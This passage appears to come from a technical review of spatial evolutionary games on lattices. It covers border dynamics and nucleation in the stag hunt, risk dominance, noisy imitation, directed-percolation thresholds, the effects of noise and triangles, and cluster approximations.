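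## Stability arguments about the border between the two phases

In the stag hunt, full cooperation and full defection can both withstand a single change of strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation starts to break down after a single error. When players are myopic, therefore, two stable phases can compete only in the stag hunt. The potential determines which phase wins, but explaining how it wins and how long that takes requires studying the border between the phases.

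### The step that moves the border

The game with T = 0.5 and S = −0.6 lies just on the defecting side of the line S = T − 1. Suppose cooperators fill the upper half of the lattice and defectors the lower half, with a flat border between them. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 + S = 2.4, but would earn 3T = 1.5 by defecting. A defector on the border has one cooperating neighbour and earns 0.5, but would earn 1 + 3S = −0.8 by cooperating. Neither gains by switching, so without errors the border stays where it is.

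Now suppose that defectors have already filled part of the next row:

```
C  C  C  C  C  C
D  D  x  y  C  C      x defects, y cooperates
D  D  D  D  D  D
```

Players x and y each have two cooperating and two defecting neighbours, so defection yields 2T = 1.0 and cooperation yields 2(1 + S) = 0.8. Player x therefore stays a defector and y becomes one, which puts the cooperator to the right of y in the same situation that y was in. The step repeats along the row until defectors fill it. In general, defection advances if 2T exceeds 2(1 + S), which is again the condition S < T − 1. Szabó and Szolnoki worked from the hypothesis that such steps determine which way the border moves at low noise, and their simulations supported it.

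Szabó and Borsos also give the average speed of a step under the logit rule. It is the chance that x turns cooperator minus the chance that y turns defector, which simplifies to

$$v = \tanh\!\left(\frac{1+S-T}{K}\right),$$

with positive values when cooperation advances. In the example at K = 0.25, y switches with probability 0.69 and x with probability 0.31, so v is −0.38. At K = 0.1 it is −0.76.

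Lower noise makes steps more reliable but rarer. A cooperator has to accept a loss of 0.9 to start a new row on a flat border. When she revises her strategy, she accepts it about 3 times in 100 at K = 0.25 and about once in 8,000 at K = 0.1. A diagonal border consists entirely of steps, so it can move without errors.

### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed choosing between two equilibria by risk dominance, which selects the strategy with the higher expected payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to play either one. Szabó and Szolnoki point out that players x and y face this mixture, because half their neighbours cooperate and half defect. Defection gives them an average of T/2 = 0.25 per game, and cooperation gives them (1 + S)/2 = 0.20.

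Another form of the same condition makes the result less surprising. A lone player who switches to defection in a fully cooperating population loses 1 − T per neighbour, here 0.5. A lone player who switches to cooperation in a fully defecting population loses −S per neighbour, here 0.6. The phase whose lone deviator loses more wins. The average payoff within each phase does not affect this comparison. Adding 10 to both R and T would raise everyone's payoff in a cooperating population by 10 per neighbour without shifting the border, since a cooperator and a defector would gain equally from each cooperating neighbour.

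This is why a stag hunt can end in all-defect, where everyone gets nothing, even though all-cooperate is also an equilibrium and gives each player 4. Errors may be needed to start a row, but once there is a step, y defects because that is better for her, and her neighbours bear most of the loss.

### How large a block of defectors must be

In the example, full cooperation is metastable, meaning it lasts only until a large enough block of defectors forms by chance. Physicists call this event nucleation.

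Consider a square block with ℓ defectors on each side. Starting a new row on one face lowers the potential by 0.9, as on any flat border. Each further defector in that row is in the position of y and raises it by 0.2. A full row therefore changes the potential by

$$0.2(\ell-1)-0.9,$$

which is −0.1 for a square of side 5 and +0.1 for a square of side 6.

Blocks can also lose a row. A defector at a corner has two neighbours of each kind and loses 0.2 by switching to cooperation. Removing a row of ℓ defectors takes ℓ − 1 such switches, after which the last defector gains by switching. For a block of side 5 the losses total 0.8, less than the 0.9 needed to add a row, so the block tends to shrink. For side 6 they total 1.0, so the block tends to grow. Both tendencies are weak near the critical size, because at K = 0.25 a difference of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.5.

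| Side of the square of defectors | Potential compared with full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 |
| 3 | −4.8 |
| 5 | −6.0 |
| 6 | −6.0 |
| 8 | −4.8 |
| 11 | 0 |
| 15 | +12.0 |

On the path from full cooperation to full defection, the potential is lowest when the defectors form a 5 × 6 rectangle with one extra defector on a long side. It is then 7.0 below its value at full cooperation, and this difference is the barrier, usually written Γ.

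Physicists have proved that this picture is right for the Ising model, and so for the myopic game. Jacquier (2025), in *Exploring Metastability in Ising models*, reviews the results, which began with work by Neves and Schonmann around 1990. In the limit of low noise, the population almost certainly passes through a near-square of the critical size with one extra site attached. Translated into payoffs, the critical side and the barrier are

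$$\ell_c=\left\lceil\frac{1-T-S}{2(T-1-S)}\right\rceil,\qquad \Gamma = 2(1-T-S)\,\ell_c-2(T-1-S)(\ell_c^2-\ell_c+1),$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For T = 0.5 they give:

| S | Critical side | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| −0.51 | 51 | 52 |
| −0.55 | 11 | 12 |
| −0.60 | 6 | 7 |
| −0.75 | 3 | 4 |
| −1.00 | 2 | 3 |

Both numbers grow without limit as S approaches the line at −0.5. *Homogeneous nucleation for Glauber and Kawasaki dynamics in large volumes* (Bovier, den Hollander and Spitoni, 2008) gives a metastable range for the magnet, which becomes 3(T − 1) < S < T − 1 in the game. The lower limit in this example is S = −1.5. Below it, a cooperator on a flat border gains by defecting, so a single defector is enough for defection to start spreading.

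### Waiting times and the size of the lattice

On a lattice of fixed size, the time until defection takes over grows like e^(Γ/K) as K goes to zero. Jacquier notes that the theorem covers the heat-bath rule, which is the physicists' name for the logit rule. The time of the takeover is unpredictable because small blocks of defectors keep forming and vanishing until one happens to exceed the critical size.

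A larger lattice has more places where that can happen. Bovier and colleagues proved that the mean wait is inversely proportional to the number of sites, and they also found the constant:

$$\text{mean wait}\approx\frac{e^{\Gamma/K}}{\tfrac43(2\ell_c-1)\,L^2}.$$

At K = 0.25 and S = −0.6, the wait is about 10 million steps for L = 100 and 600,000 for L = 400. These figures are rough because the constant applies to the Metropolis rule in the limit of low noise. At K = 0.25, errors roughen the edges of a block and make them easier to form, so the true waits are probably shorter. Ordinary simulations can run for 600,000 steps, but one that stops after 10,000 could easily make cooperation look stable when it is not.

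The wait stops shrinking once the lattice is very large. Many blocks then form far apart, and a typical player becomes a defector when a block that began elsewhere reaches her. Cerf and Manzo (2011), in *Nucleation and growth for the Ising model in d dimensions*, show that for a weak field this takes a time of order e^(κ/K), where in two dimensions

$$\kappa=\frac{\Gamma_1+\Gamma_2}{3}.$$

Γ₂ is the barrier for a block and Γ₁ the barrier for a new row on its face. With Γ₂ = 7.0 and Γ₁ = 0.9, κ is about 2.63, and at K = 0.25 the time is of order 40,000 steps. By their argument, the change from one block to many occurs at a side length of order e^((Γ₂−κ)/2K), which is roughly 6,000 here. Some lattices in the literature are that large, but most are smaller, so one simulation can lose cooperation through a single block while another simulation of the same game loses it through many.

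Cirillo and Lebowitz, in *Metastability in the two-dimensional Ising model with free boundary conditions*, found that on a square lattice that does not wrap around, the critical block forms in a corner, where two of its sides face no opponents. Players at the edge of such a lattice play fewer games, so the magnetic formula needs a small correction. Counting the links directly for T = 0.5 and S = −0.6 gives a barrier of 2.2 in a corner, compared with 7.0 in the interior. Wrapping the lattice around, as most simulators do, therefore helps the metastable phase persist.

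### Hysteresis and the starting state

Suppose someone simulates a 400 × 400 lattice at T = 0.5 and K = 0.25, starts with everyone cooperating, and slowly lowers S. The two phases are equally stable at S = −0.5, but the population keeps cooperating past that point. At S = −0.55, the formula gives a wait of about 10¹⁴ steps before a critical block of defectors appears. The wait falls to 600,000 steps at −0.6 and to about ten at −0.75. If S then rises again, defection persists past −0.5 in the same way. The barrier for a block of cooperators falls to 7.0 at about S = −0.43.

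A run with around half a million steps at each value would thus show hysteresis, losing cooperation near −0.6 and regaining it near −0.43. Between those values, the outcome of the run depends on the population's starting state, although the long-run distribution does not. A longer run or a larger lattice narrows the hysteresis loop. Higher noise also narrows it, until the loop closes where the first-order line ends.

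A random half-and-half start largely avoids the problem, because it already contains borders between the two phases. This helps explain how Szabó and Szolnoki could find the transition at S = T − 1 at a noise level where a cooperating population can persist well past it. To locate the transition more accurately, Szabó and Borsos recommend starting with half the lattice in each phase and finding the payoffs at which the border's average speed is zero.

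These arguments all depend on errors. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, consider a grid where players adopt a strategy whenever at least two neighbours have it. A finite group with that strategy, however large, can fill out the smallest rectangle around it but cannot grow beyond it. The rectangular blocks of defectors in the previous section's noise-free runs stop in the same way, because their corners hold and their flat sides cannot advance. Szabó and Borsos report that about a third of noise-free runs on the line S = T − 1, where steps favour neither phase, end in straight stripes.

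### Equilibrium selection among economists

Economists came to risk dominance through a different problem, which was that a game with two equilibria gives no prediction. They therefore asked which equilibrium survives rare mistakes. In 1990, Dean Foster and Peyton Young defined a state as stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays above zero as the error rate goes to zero. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, showed that only the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable in two-strategy coordination games.

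Szabó and Fáth explain the result with their harsher stag hunt, in which hunting stag is better only if more than two thirds of the others do so. Any two players can meet, and each player chooses the best response except for an error with probability ε. In a population of 30, about ten errors are enough to switch everyone from stag to hare, while about twenty are needed to switch everyone back. For small ε, the rates of these switches are proportional to ε¹⁰ and ε²⁰, so as errors become rare the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

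With 3,000 players, however, the first switch needs about 1,000 errors at nearly the same time. Ellison et al. (2016) object that a long-run outcome is relevant only if the population reaches it in a reasonable time, and that with a constant error rate the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of players.

Local interaction removes this dependence on population size. For the same stag hunt on the square lattice under the logit rule, the formula above gives a critical side of 2. Three hare hunters in an L shape are enough, whether the lattice has 30 players or 3 million. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, had already argued that history largely determines what people play in large populations with uniform matching, while the pressure towards the risk-dominant equilibrium may decide what they play when they meet only a few neighbours.

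Montanari and Saberi show that the barrier depends on how the links are arranged, not only on how many neighbours each player has. For the logit rule, they prove that the barrier on a grid stays below a bound that does not depend on the number of players. On a random network where everyone has the same number of links, the barrier grows in proportion to the population, provided the advantage of the risk-dominant strategy is not too large. This difference can arise even when every player has four partners in both networks. On the grid, a block's interior grows faster than its edge, whereas on the random network most groups have so many links to outsiders that no block can shelter its members. They also recover Young's earlier result that if the new strategy can establish itself in groups of at most k players, the barrier is at most of order k², whatever the total population.

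These theorems take their limits in different orders. Stochastic stability fixes the population and lets the noise go to zero. *Stochastic stability in spatial games* shows that, on a lattice with two strategies, the probability of the risk-dominant arrangement then goes to 1 because that arrangement has the largest potential. Ensemble stability, as Szabó and Fáth call it, following Miękisz, fixes a low noise level and lets the population grow without limit. In the stag hunt, both orders give the same phase away from the line S = T − 1. With three strategies they can give different phases, and *Statistical mechanics of spatial evolutionary games* gives examples. Blume notes that his selection result still holds if the noise dies out slowly enough during play, but that the argument fails if it dies out quickly.

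The lattice therefore only partly answers the objection about waiting, because the wait no longer explodes with the number of players but still explodes as the noise falls. In the example with S = −0.6, lowering K from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the estimated wait on a 400 × 400 lattice from 600,000 steps to about 10²⁴. On an unlimited lattice, the estimate at K = 0.1 is several hundred billion steps. If each player reconsidered once a day, even 600,000 steps would take more than 1,600 years, and a wait a hundred times shorter would still take 16 years. So at low noise, where the selection theorems are sharpest, a population that starts out cooperating may never last long enough for them to apply. A population that starts with large patches of both strategies already has the borders along which defection can spread.

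## Simulations in which players copy neighbours with errors

Imitators judge a strategy by what a neighbour earns with it, so the potential no longer determines where the population ends up. Nobody has found a comparable formula for noisy imitation on the square lattice, and most of what researchers know about this rule comes from simulations. In these simulations, cooperators and defectors coexist in a phase between all-cooperate and all-defect, near the corner T = 1, S = 0.

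In 2010, Szabó and colleagues measured the width of the region where both strategies persist, on the border S = 0 (the weak prisoner's dilemma) with noise K = 0.25. Cooperators fill the lattice if T is below 0.942 and die out if T is above 1.074. Between these values, the share of cooperators falls from 1 to 0 without a jump at either end. The lattices had 400 × 400 players, and up to 2,000 × 2,000 near the thresholds. A well-mixed population of imitators would switch from all cooperators to all defectors at T = 1, whatever the noise.

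Some cooperators survive on the lattice up to a temptation of T = 1.074, and some defectors survive down to T = 0.942. At that lower value the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because a player never gains by defecting when T is below 1 and S = 0. Along this line, cooperators therefore fill the population only outside the dilemma, and within it they can at most coexist with defectors.

### How a minority survives

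When T = 0.95 and S = 0, a single defector among cooperators earns 4T = 3.8. She would earn 4 by cooperating, but imitators compare their payoffs only with those of their neighbours. Each of her neighbours has lost one cooperating partner and earns 3, so defection looks profitable to them. At K = 0.25, a neighbour who picks her as a model copies her with probability 0.96. The two adjacent defectors then earn 3T = 2.85 each, slightly less than the cooperators around them, and one of the two soon goes back to cooperating. If the original defector does so, defection has moved by one site.

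Szabó and Fáth describe the result as a random walk. Solitary defectors wander over the lattice, occasionally split in two, and often merge when they meet. A lone defector can also disappear by copying a less successful cooperator, which at these payoffs happens in about 4 per cent of its revisions. Defection survives in the long run only if splitting keeps up with merging and disappearing.

In *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, Hauert and Szabó (2025) studied the donation game and let the cost-to-benefit ratio r become negative, so that cooperators gain from their own cooperation. They call defectors in this range spiteful, because they hurt themselves but hurt their neighbours more. At K = 0.1 the two strategies coexisted for r between −0.0688 and 0.0211, which corresponds to T between 0.936 and 1.022 on the usual scale, with S = 1 − T. For cooperators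 to survive at this noise level, the benefit has to be more than 47 times the cost. The coexistence phase therefore extends only slightly into the strict prisoner's dilemma, where exploited cooperators have a negative payoff. With S = 0 and the same noise, Szabó and Fáth still show colonies of cooperators at T = 1.036.

Near the other threshold, cooperators are the minority and survive in colonies. Szabó and Tőke observed these colonies change shape, drift, merge, break up and sometimes vanish. A cooperator in the middle of a colony earns 4, and one on a flat side earns 3, far more than the defector it faces.

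In the earlier example with T = 1.2, S = −0.1 and K = 0.25, imitators moved a straight border in favour of cooperation, yet that game lies well inside the all-defect phase. Cooperators lose their advantage once the border is uneven. The first defector to switch has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 0.7, and when she next revises she returns to defection with probability 0.72. If a longer stretch of a new row does form, the cooperator at its end earns 1.8 and the defector next to her earns 2.4. The cooperator then turns defector with probability 0.25, and the defector turns cooperator with probability 0.24. The row therefore barely keeps its length even with a solid mass of cooperators behind it, and a small colony has corners on every side.

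### Directed percolation

Both thresholds belong to a class of transitions called directed percolation. The name comes from water seeping down through porous rock. Suppose each channel from one layer to the next is open with some fixed probability. The water can keep flowing down forever only if that probability exceeds a sharp threshold. Otherwise, it stops at some depth. In the lattice game, time corresponds to depth and the rare strategy corresponds to the water.

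The contact process, which Harris proposed in 1974, is a model of an epidemic in which infected sites infect their neighbours at one rate and recover at another. Infection can spread only from infected sites, just as cooperation near the upper threshold and defection near the lower one can spread only from players who already use them.

Hans-Karl Janssen and Peter Grassberger conjectured in the early 1980s that all continuous transitions of this kind share the same exponents if a single quantity describes the activity, there is one absorbing state, interactions are short-ranged, and no special symmetry or conservation law applies. Near the upper threshold, the game effectively meets the second condition, although it has two absorbing states, all-cooperate and all-defect. A few defectors would spread through a population of cooperators there, so only all-defect can absorb the population, except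 by rare chance on small lattices.

In two dimensions, the exponent for the share of the vanishing strategy is about 0.58. Two other quantities grow without limit as the distance Δ between the temptation b and its threshold shrinks:

$$\xi\propto\Delta^{-0.733},\qquad \tau\propto\Delta^{-1.295}.$$

Here ξ is the distance over which players' strategies are correlated, and τ is the time the population needs to settle. Moving ten times closer to the threshold cuts the rare strategy's share to about a quarter of its value, makes the correlated regions about five times as wide, and makes the settling time twenty times as long. Exactly at the threshold the population never settles, and the share decays with time as t to the power −0.45. Simulations therefore need large lattices and long runs, or they can easily put the threshold in the wrong place. On a small lattice the rare strategy may die out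 by chance, and in a short run it may still be declining when the measurement begins.

Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, derive the connection from the imitation rule. They average over patches of many players and obtain an equation for the local share of cooperators when it is small,

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=\rho\,(u+v\rho-w\rho^2)+D\nabla^2\rho+s\,\zeta\sqrt{\rho}\, .$$

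The coefficient u is the growth rate of cooperators when they are rare, and v and w describe how growth changes as they become common. The term with D spreads them to neighbouring patches. The last term is random noise ζ of strength s, and its factor √ρ makes it vanish where there are no cooperators to copy. This is the standard equation for directed percolation. In ordinary two-player games in the dilemma near S = 0, v is negative, so cooperators grow more slowly as they become common and their share can rise from zero without a jump. (Enough three-player games can make v positive, and then the averaged equation does give a jump.)

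Their simulations are also the most demanding test so far. They placed a single cooperator among defectors on a triangular lattice of up to 4,096 × 4,096 sites and repeated the two-player game about 460 million times. At the threshold, the chance that any cooperators were left after t steps fell as t to the power −0.44, compared with −0.4505 for directed percolation. The average number of cooperators grew with exponent 0.22 (0.2295 expected), and the square of the distance they had spread grew with exponent 1.135 (1.1325 expected). In a well-mixed population, the three exponents would be −1, 0 and 1.

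### Players who also play against themselves

Following Nowak and May, Szabó and Tőke (1998) let each player also play a game against herself, which gives a cooperator an extra 1 and a defector nothing. One justification is that a site may represent a small group of like-minded individuals rather than one person. Including this game shifts the whole phase diagram, and most later models leave it out.

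A defector among cooperators still earns 4b, but her neighbours now earn 4 instead of 3, so defection looks attractive to them only if b is above 1. This lets the all-cooperate phase extend above b = 1. On lattices with sides of 200 to 1,000 players, Szabó and Tőke found coexistence between b = 1.2687 and 1.6644 at K = 0.5. The exponents for the vanishing strategies were 0.62 ± 0.05 and 0.59 ± 0.03, consistent with directed percolation. At K = 0.1, cooperators survived up to b = 1.8472, with an exponent of 0.56 ± 0.03.

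At that lower noise level they couldn't find a power law for the disappearance of defectors. They attribute this to the rates at which small groups of defectors move, split and vanish, which change very sharply with b when K is small and so distort the curve except extremely close to the threshold. The share of cooperators also fell in steps, at values of b such as 4/3 and 3/2, where a defector and a nearby cooperator swap places in the payoff ranking. For example, a defector with one defecting neighbour earns 3b and the cooperators next to the defector earn 4, so the defector earns more only when b is above 4/3.

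With the extra payoff, the game in which cooperation fills the lattice is not a true prisoner's dilemma. A player with n cooperating neighbours earns n + 1 by cooperating and nb by defecting. If all her neighbours defect, she earns 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so defection is no longer the best choice whatever her neighbours do. For b below 1.25, cooperation is the best choice whatever they do, and most of the all-cooperate phase at K = 0.5 lies in that range.

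Santos, Ferreira and Figueiredo (2017), in *Phase diagram and criticality of the two-dimensional prisoner's dilemma model*, ran both versions side by side. They used lattices of 100 × 100 and 200 × 200 players, with 200 runs at each setting. Each run had up to 100,000 steps to settle and as many again for measurement. At K = 1 they obtained:

| | Without self-interaction | With self-interaction |
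|---|---|---|
| All-cooperate ends at b = | 0.9765 | 1.3110 |
| Exponent for the share of defectors there | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| All-defect begins at b = | 1.0354 | 1.6305 |
| Exponent for the share of cooperators there | 0.587 | 0.557 |
| Exponents for the decay in time at the two thresholds | 0.443 and 0.455 | 0.430 and 0.435 |

Directed percolation predicts exponents of about 0.58 for the shares and 0.45 for the decay. Santos and colleagues wrongly describe the 1998 model as lacking self-interaction. The results comparable to that model are in the right-hand column, where the thresholds resemble the 1998 values at K = 0.5.

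The measurements become harder as noise rises. Fitting an exponent to the shares requires data from settled populations in which the vanishing strategy is already rare. Santos and colleagues could get such data only up to K = 2 without self-interaction and up to K = 10 with it. At higher noise, the vanishing strategy's share in their simulations seemed to drop from a substantial value to zero. They did not interpret this as a first-order transition, because the share still decayed over time according to the expected power law. At K = 10 without self-interaction, for instance, the share of defectors at the lower threshold decayed with an exponent of 0.435.

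Their reading is probably right. The coexistence phase at K = 10 runs only from 0.9977 to 1.0015, so the region where one strategy is rare must be even narrower. A lattice of 200 × 200 players loses its last few cooperators or defectors by chance before reaching that region. Still, exponents from such small lattices are weaker evidence than those from the much larger lattices of Villegas and Meloni.

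### The best amount of noise

In 2005, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, mapped how the upper threshold changes with noise on the border S = 0. Their diagram has K on one axis and the temptation b on the other. On the square lattice the threshold starts at b = 1 when K is close to zero, rises to a maximum near K = 0.32, and sinks back towards 1 as K grows. Values from several papers give an idea of the scale:

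| Noise K | All-cooperate ends at b = | All-defect begins at b = | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.942 | 1.074 | Szabó and colleagues, 2010 |
| 0.4 | 0.9520 | 1.0728 | Szabó and Fáth |
| 1 | 0.9765 | 1.0354 | Santos and colleagues |
| 10 | 0.9977 | 1.0015 | Santos and colleagues |

If b stays at 1.03 while K rises from zero, the population crosses the curve twice. Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators first survive at K = 0.084, become most common at an intermediate noise level, and die out again at K = 1.151. Both transitions are continuous and belong to the directed percolation class. Hauert and Szabó found a curve with the same hump in the donation game, peaking near K = 0.3.

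It may seem odd that errors help cooperators. Consider a square block of four cooperators at b = 1.05, and suppose that a defector beside it has just copied one of them:

```
D  D  D  D  D
D  C  C  z  D      z defects
D  C  C  n  D      n has just become a cooperator
D  D  D  D  D
```

Player z touches both the block and the newcomer and earns 2b = 2.1. The cooperator to her left earns 2, and n earns 1. At K = 0.02, if the cooperator on the left picks z as her model, she copies z with probability 0.993, so the block is likely to lose a member as a result of growing. At K = 0.3 that probability is only 0.58, and z copies the cooperator in the opposite case with probability 0.42, so noise nearly cancels the defectors' small advantage at the edge. Differences of a whole unit or more, such as those that favour cooperators on a flat side, still matter at K = 0.3, where a player copies a neighbour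 who earns one unit more with probability 0.97. At K = 10 this probability is 0.52, so even large differences hardly matter.

When K is very large, players copy each other almost regardless of payoff. Physicists call this the voter model, after voters who adopt the opinion of a random neighbour. Without self-interaction, both thresholds then approach b = 1. With self-interaction, Santos and colleagues found that the upper threshold falls from 2 to about 3/2, and that coexistence remained between 1.462 and 1.540 at K = 100. At the limits b = 1 and b = 3/2, a player with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours would earn the same from either strategy (2 = 2b without self-interaction, 3 = 2b with it).

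At the other extreme, with no noise (K = 0), the lower boundary is hard to define. Santos and colleagues put the end of the all-cooperate phase at b = 3/4, where a lone defector's payoff of 4b equals the 3 that her neighbours earn. Above that value, a lone defector can never vanish by error, but she can merge with others. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026) analysed a similar process in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, in which players on a random network each contribute to a pot shared with their neighbours. Without noise, and with a high return on contributions, defectors shrink to clusters of one or two that move around the network and merge. The share of defectors falls in proportion to 1/t until a single cluster is left. Whether this counts as coexistence depends on the definition, since a single surviving defector on a lattice of a million players keeps the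 population from reaching the absorbing all-cooperate state.

Low noise also makes the simulations harder to run. At K = 0.1 and r = −0.07, just inside the all-cooperate phase, Hauert and Szabó still saw a few defectors, far fewer than one in 100,000 players, after 10 million steps on a lattice of 10,000 × 10,000 players. To run the simulation at all, they kept a list of the rare players and updated only those and their neighbours.

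### Triangles

Noisy imitation does not always produce the hump. In 2005, Szabó and colleagues compared three lattices on which every player has four neighbours. The square lattice contains no triangles, meaning that no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. The second lattice consists of groups of four in which everyone plays with everyone else, and each member has one link to a different group. It contains many triangles, but they do not connect from group to group. The kagome lattice, named after a Japanese basket-weaving pattern, consists of triangles that touch at their corners, so one can cross the whole lattice by going from triangle to triangle.

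The groups of four gave almost the same diagram as the square lattice, but the kagome lattice gave a very different one. Its threshold is b = 3/2 at K = 0, and noise only lowers it.

Szabó and Fáth explain the value 3/2 by following a single triangle of cooperators among defectors. Each of the three earns 2. A defector in an adjoining triangle touches one of them, earns b, and is likely to copy her. The adjoining triangle then has two cooperators and one defector. The defector earns 2b, but the cooperator at the shared corner now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. If b is below 3/2, the defector copies the cooperator at the shared corner, which completes the triangle. The newcomer earns only 1 and may return to defection first, but the process can then start again, and complete triangles resist defectors when noise is low. On the square lattice, player z also had two cooperating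 neighbours, but neither earned more than 2 because they were not neighbours of each other.

Cooperators also survive at low noise on the triangular lattice and on a square lattice where players interact with diagonal neighbours too. They die out on the honeycomb and simple cubic lattices, which have no triangles. From this, Szabó and colleagues conjectured in 2005 that cooperation survives in the limit of no noise only if overlapping triangles span the whole structure. They noted one exception, a chain where players interact with their first and second neighbours, and nobody has proved the rule. In practice, results from the usual four-neighbour square grid do not carry over even to other grids with four neighbours. Hauert and Szabó regard the survival of spiteful defectors as a peculiarity of neighbourhoods without triangles.

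### Calculations with pairs and clusters

Since an exact solution is missing, theorists use approximations that keep track of small groups of neighbouring players. The simplest, the mean-field approximation, follows only the share of cooperators and treats all players as strangers. It misses the coexistence phase altogether. The pair approximation also follows how often two neighbours both cooperate, both defect, or differ. To work out payoffs it needs the probabilities of larger groups, and it builds them from pairs. For three players in a row,

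$$p(x,y,z)\approx\frac{p(x,y)\,p(y,z)}{p(y)} ,$$

where p(x, y) is the probability that two neighbours have strategies x and y. The formula assumes that once we know what the middle player does, her neighbours' strategies tell us nothing about each other. On a network without loops this is a reasonable guess. On the square lattice, two neighbours of the same player often have another neighbour in common, so their strategies are related in ways that the formula leaves out.

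The pair approximation correctly predicts coexistence, but over far too wide a range of b. As K goes to zero, the threshold at which it predicts cooperators die out tends to b = 2, while the simulated threshold tends to 1. When Szabó and colleagues followed blocks of 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 players instead of pairs, they recovered the hump in the threshold and its return to 1 at both ends of the range of K. At K = 0.4, the 3 × 3 calculation gives a threshold of 1.0661, compared with 1.0728 in simulations.

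These methods are least reliable on the question of whether a transition is a jump. At K = 0.4 the 2 × 2 version has the cooperators' share dropping suddenly to zero, and in the 3 × 3 version it falls to zero in a straight line. The simulations show neither. For the donation game at K = 0.1, Hauert and Szabó's four-site calculation gives a jump from about 21 per cent cooperators to none at r = 0.0039, whereas simulated cooperators decline continuously until r = 0.0211. Szabó and Tőke had met the same problem in 1998, when clusters of four and six players gave a continuous transition and clusters of five gave a jump, although the five-player version was the most accurate elsewhere. A larger cluster does not cure this completely. Close to the threshold, correlations extend across distances far greater than any block that a theorist can handle, so no finite cluster yields the exponent 0.58.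 **A jump in a cluster calculation is therefore no evidence of a first-order transition until a simulation confirms it.**

Takiguchi and Nemoto use a different refinement, sorting players by their own strategy and by how many of their neighbours cooperate. With four neighbours this gives ten categories, each with its own equation. The method treats the network as an infinite tree. In their public goods game, each cooperator puts 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by a factor and shared equally among the five members. At very high noise, they solved the equations near the voter model and found no coexistence phase, only one boundary at a factor of 5, where a contributor gets back exactly what she put in. Without noise there were jumps at 2.5 and 5. Both results agreed with simulations of 100,000 players. However, the equations missed a sharp bend in the boundary at low noise, and in them wandering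 defectors persist forever, because walkers on an infinite tree may never meet. Takiguchi and Nemoto also warn that the high-noise result does not carry over to a two-dimensional lattice, where the strategy that takes over depends more on the starting shares than on the payoffs.

### Where the jump remains

Cooperators and defectors can coexist only if small islands of the rarer strategy can reproduce, and in much of the stag hunt they cannot. At T = 0.5 and S = −0.6, a lone defector among cooperators earns 2.0 while her neighbours earn 2.4, and a lone cooperator among defectors earns −2.4 while her neighbours earn 0.5. In both cases the lone player usually copies a neighbour, and her strategy disappears. Regions of all cooperators and all defectors then compete along their borders until one strategy fills the population.

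In their 2010 comparison, Szabó and colleagues found a first-order transition in the stag hunt under all three rules they simulated: noisy imitation, the myopic update, and an update in which two neighbours choose together. Few other features of the diagram are the same under all three rules.

The position of the jump may well depend on the update rule, however, because the potential gives the line S = T − 1 only for myopic players. At T = 0.5, S = −0.6 and K = 0.25, just on the defecting side of that line, a half-finished row of cooperators on the border between cooperators and defectors tends to shrink under the myopic rule. Under noisy imitation it tends to grow, because the defector next to its end becomes a cooperator with probability 0.33, while the cooperator at the end becomes a defector with probability 0.23. This suggests that imitation moves the jump towards lower S and enlarges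 the cooperating phase, but the example with T = 1.2 shows that steps on a straight border are not enough to establish this.

In the weak prisoner's dilemma (S = 0), cooperators on a chain cannot survive if players interact only with the two people next to them, because at a border between the strategies the cooperator earns at most 1 and the defector at least b. If players also interact with the next two people along, each again has four neighbours. In the 2005 simulations of this chain, the population switched sharply from all cooperators to all defectors as b increased, with no coexistence in between.

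Szabó and Fáth later qualified this. The two thresholds coincide, at a value above b = 1, only if the noise K exceeds a certain level. Below that level a coexistence phase appears, and its upper edge returns to b = 1 as K goes to zero. They call these results preliminary because the chain takes an extremely long time to settle. If they hold, the chain at higher noise, unlike the square lattice, has an all-cooperate phase that extends above T = 1 without any payoff from self-interaction.

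### Copying people one does not play with

All the models so far assume that players copy the same people they play with. Hauert and Szabó also tried a model in which each player plays with her four nearest neighbours but compares herself with the four players diagonally next to her and copies one of them. If the lattice is coloured like a chessboard, a player's diagonal neighbours are on her own colour and her nearest neighbours are on the other. The population therefore consists of two groups, and each player plays only with the other group and learns only from her own.

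At K = 0.5, close to the noise level that suits cooperators best in the ordinary model, they found four regimes in the donation game:

| Cost-to-benefit ratio r | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Above 0.0406 | Everyone defects |
| 0.0074 to 0.0406 | Coexistence, with equal shares of cooperators in both groups |
| 0.0018 to 0.0074 | Coexistence, with more cooperators in one group than in the other |
| Below 0.0018 | Usually one group cooperates and the other defects |

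The extinction of cooperators at 0.0406 again follows directed percolation, with the exponent 0.58. At r = 0.0074, players on one colour of square begin to cooperate more than players on the other, who on average exploit them, although the rules treat white and black squares alike. The difference between the two groups' shares of cooperators grows as the distance from this threshold to the power 1/8, as the magnetisation does in the Ising model. The imbalance appears roughly when more than half of the whole population cooperates. A random start delays it considerably, because regions where white squares cooperate more form alongside regions where black squares do, and these have to grow until one kind covers the lattice. Hauert and Szabó therefore recommend starting with unequal shares of cooperators on the two colours.

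Ordinary imitation rules out such a pattern, because the cooperators surrounding a defector would copy her. With diagonal copying, her partners never compare themselves with her.

When cooperators give up less, the result then becomes less equal and eventually unstable. As r falls below about 0.003, patches where both groups defect occasionally grow past a critical size and sweep through a large area. They stop when they run into a small cluster in which both groups cooperate. That cluster spreads through the defectors, and then patches where one group exploits the other invade it. On a lattice of 2,000 × 2,000 players, cooperation repeatedly crashed in the more cooperative group and slowly recovered. On smaller lattices, a crash may end this cycle permanently. Of two runs with 1,000 × 1,000 players at r = 0.0018, one ended with everybody defecting and the other with only one group cooperating.

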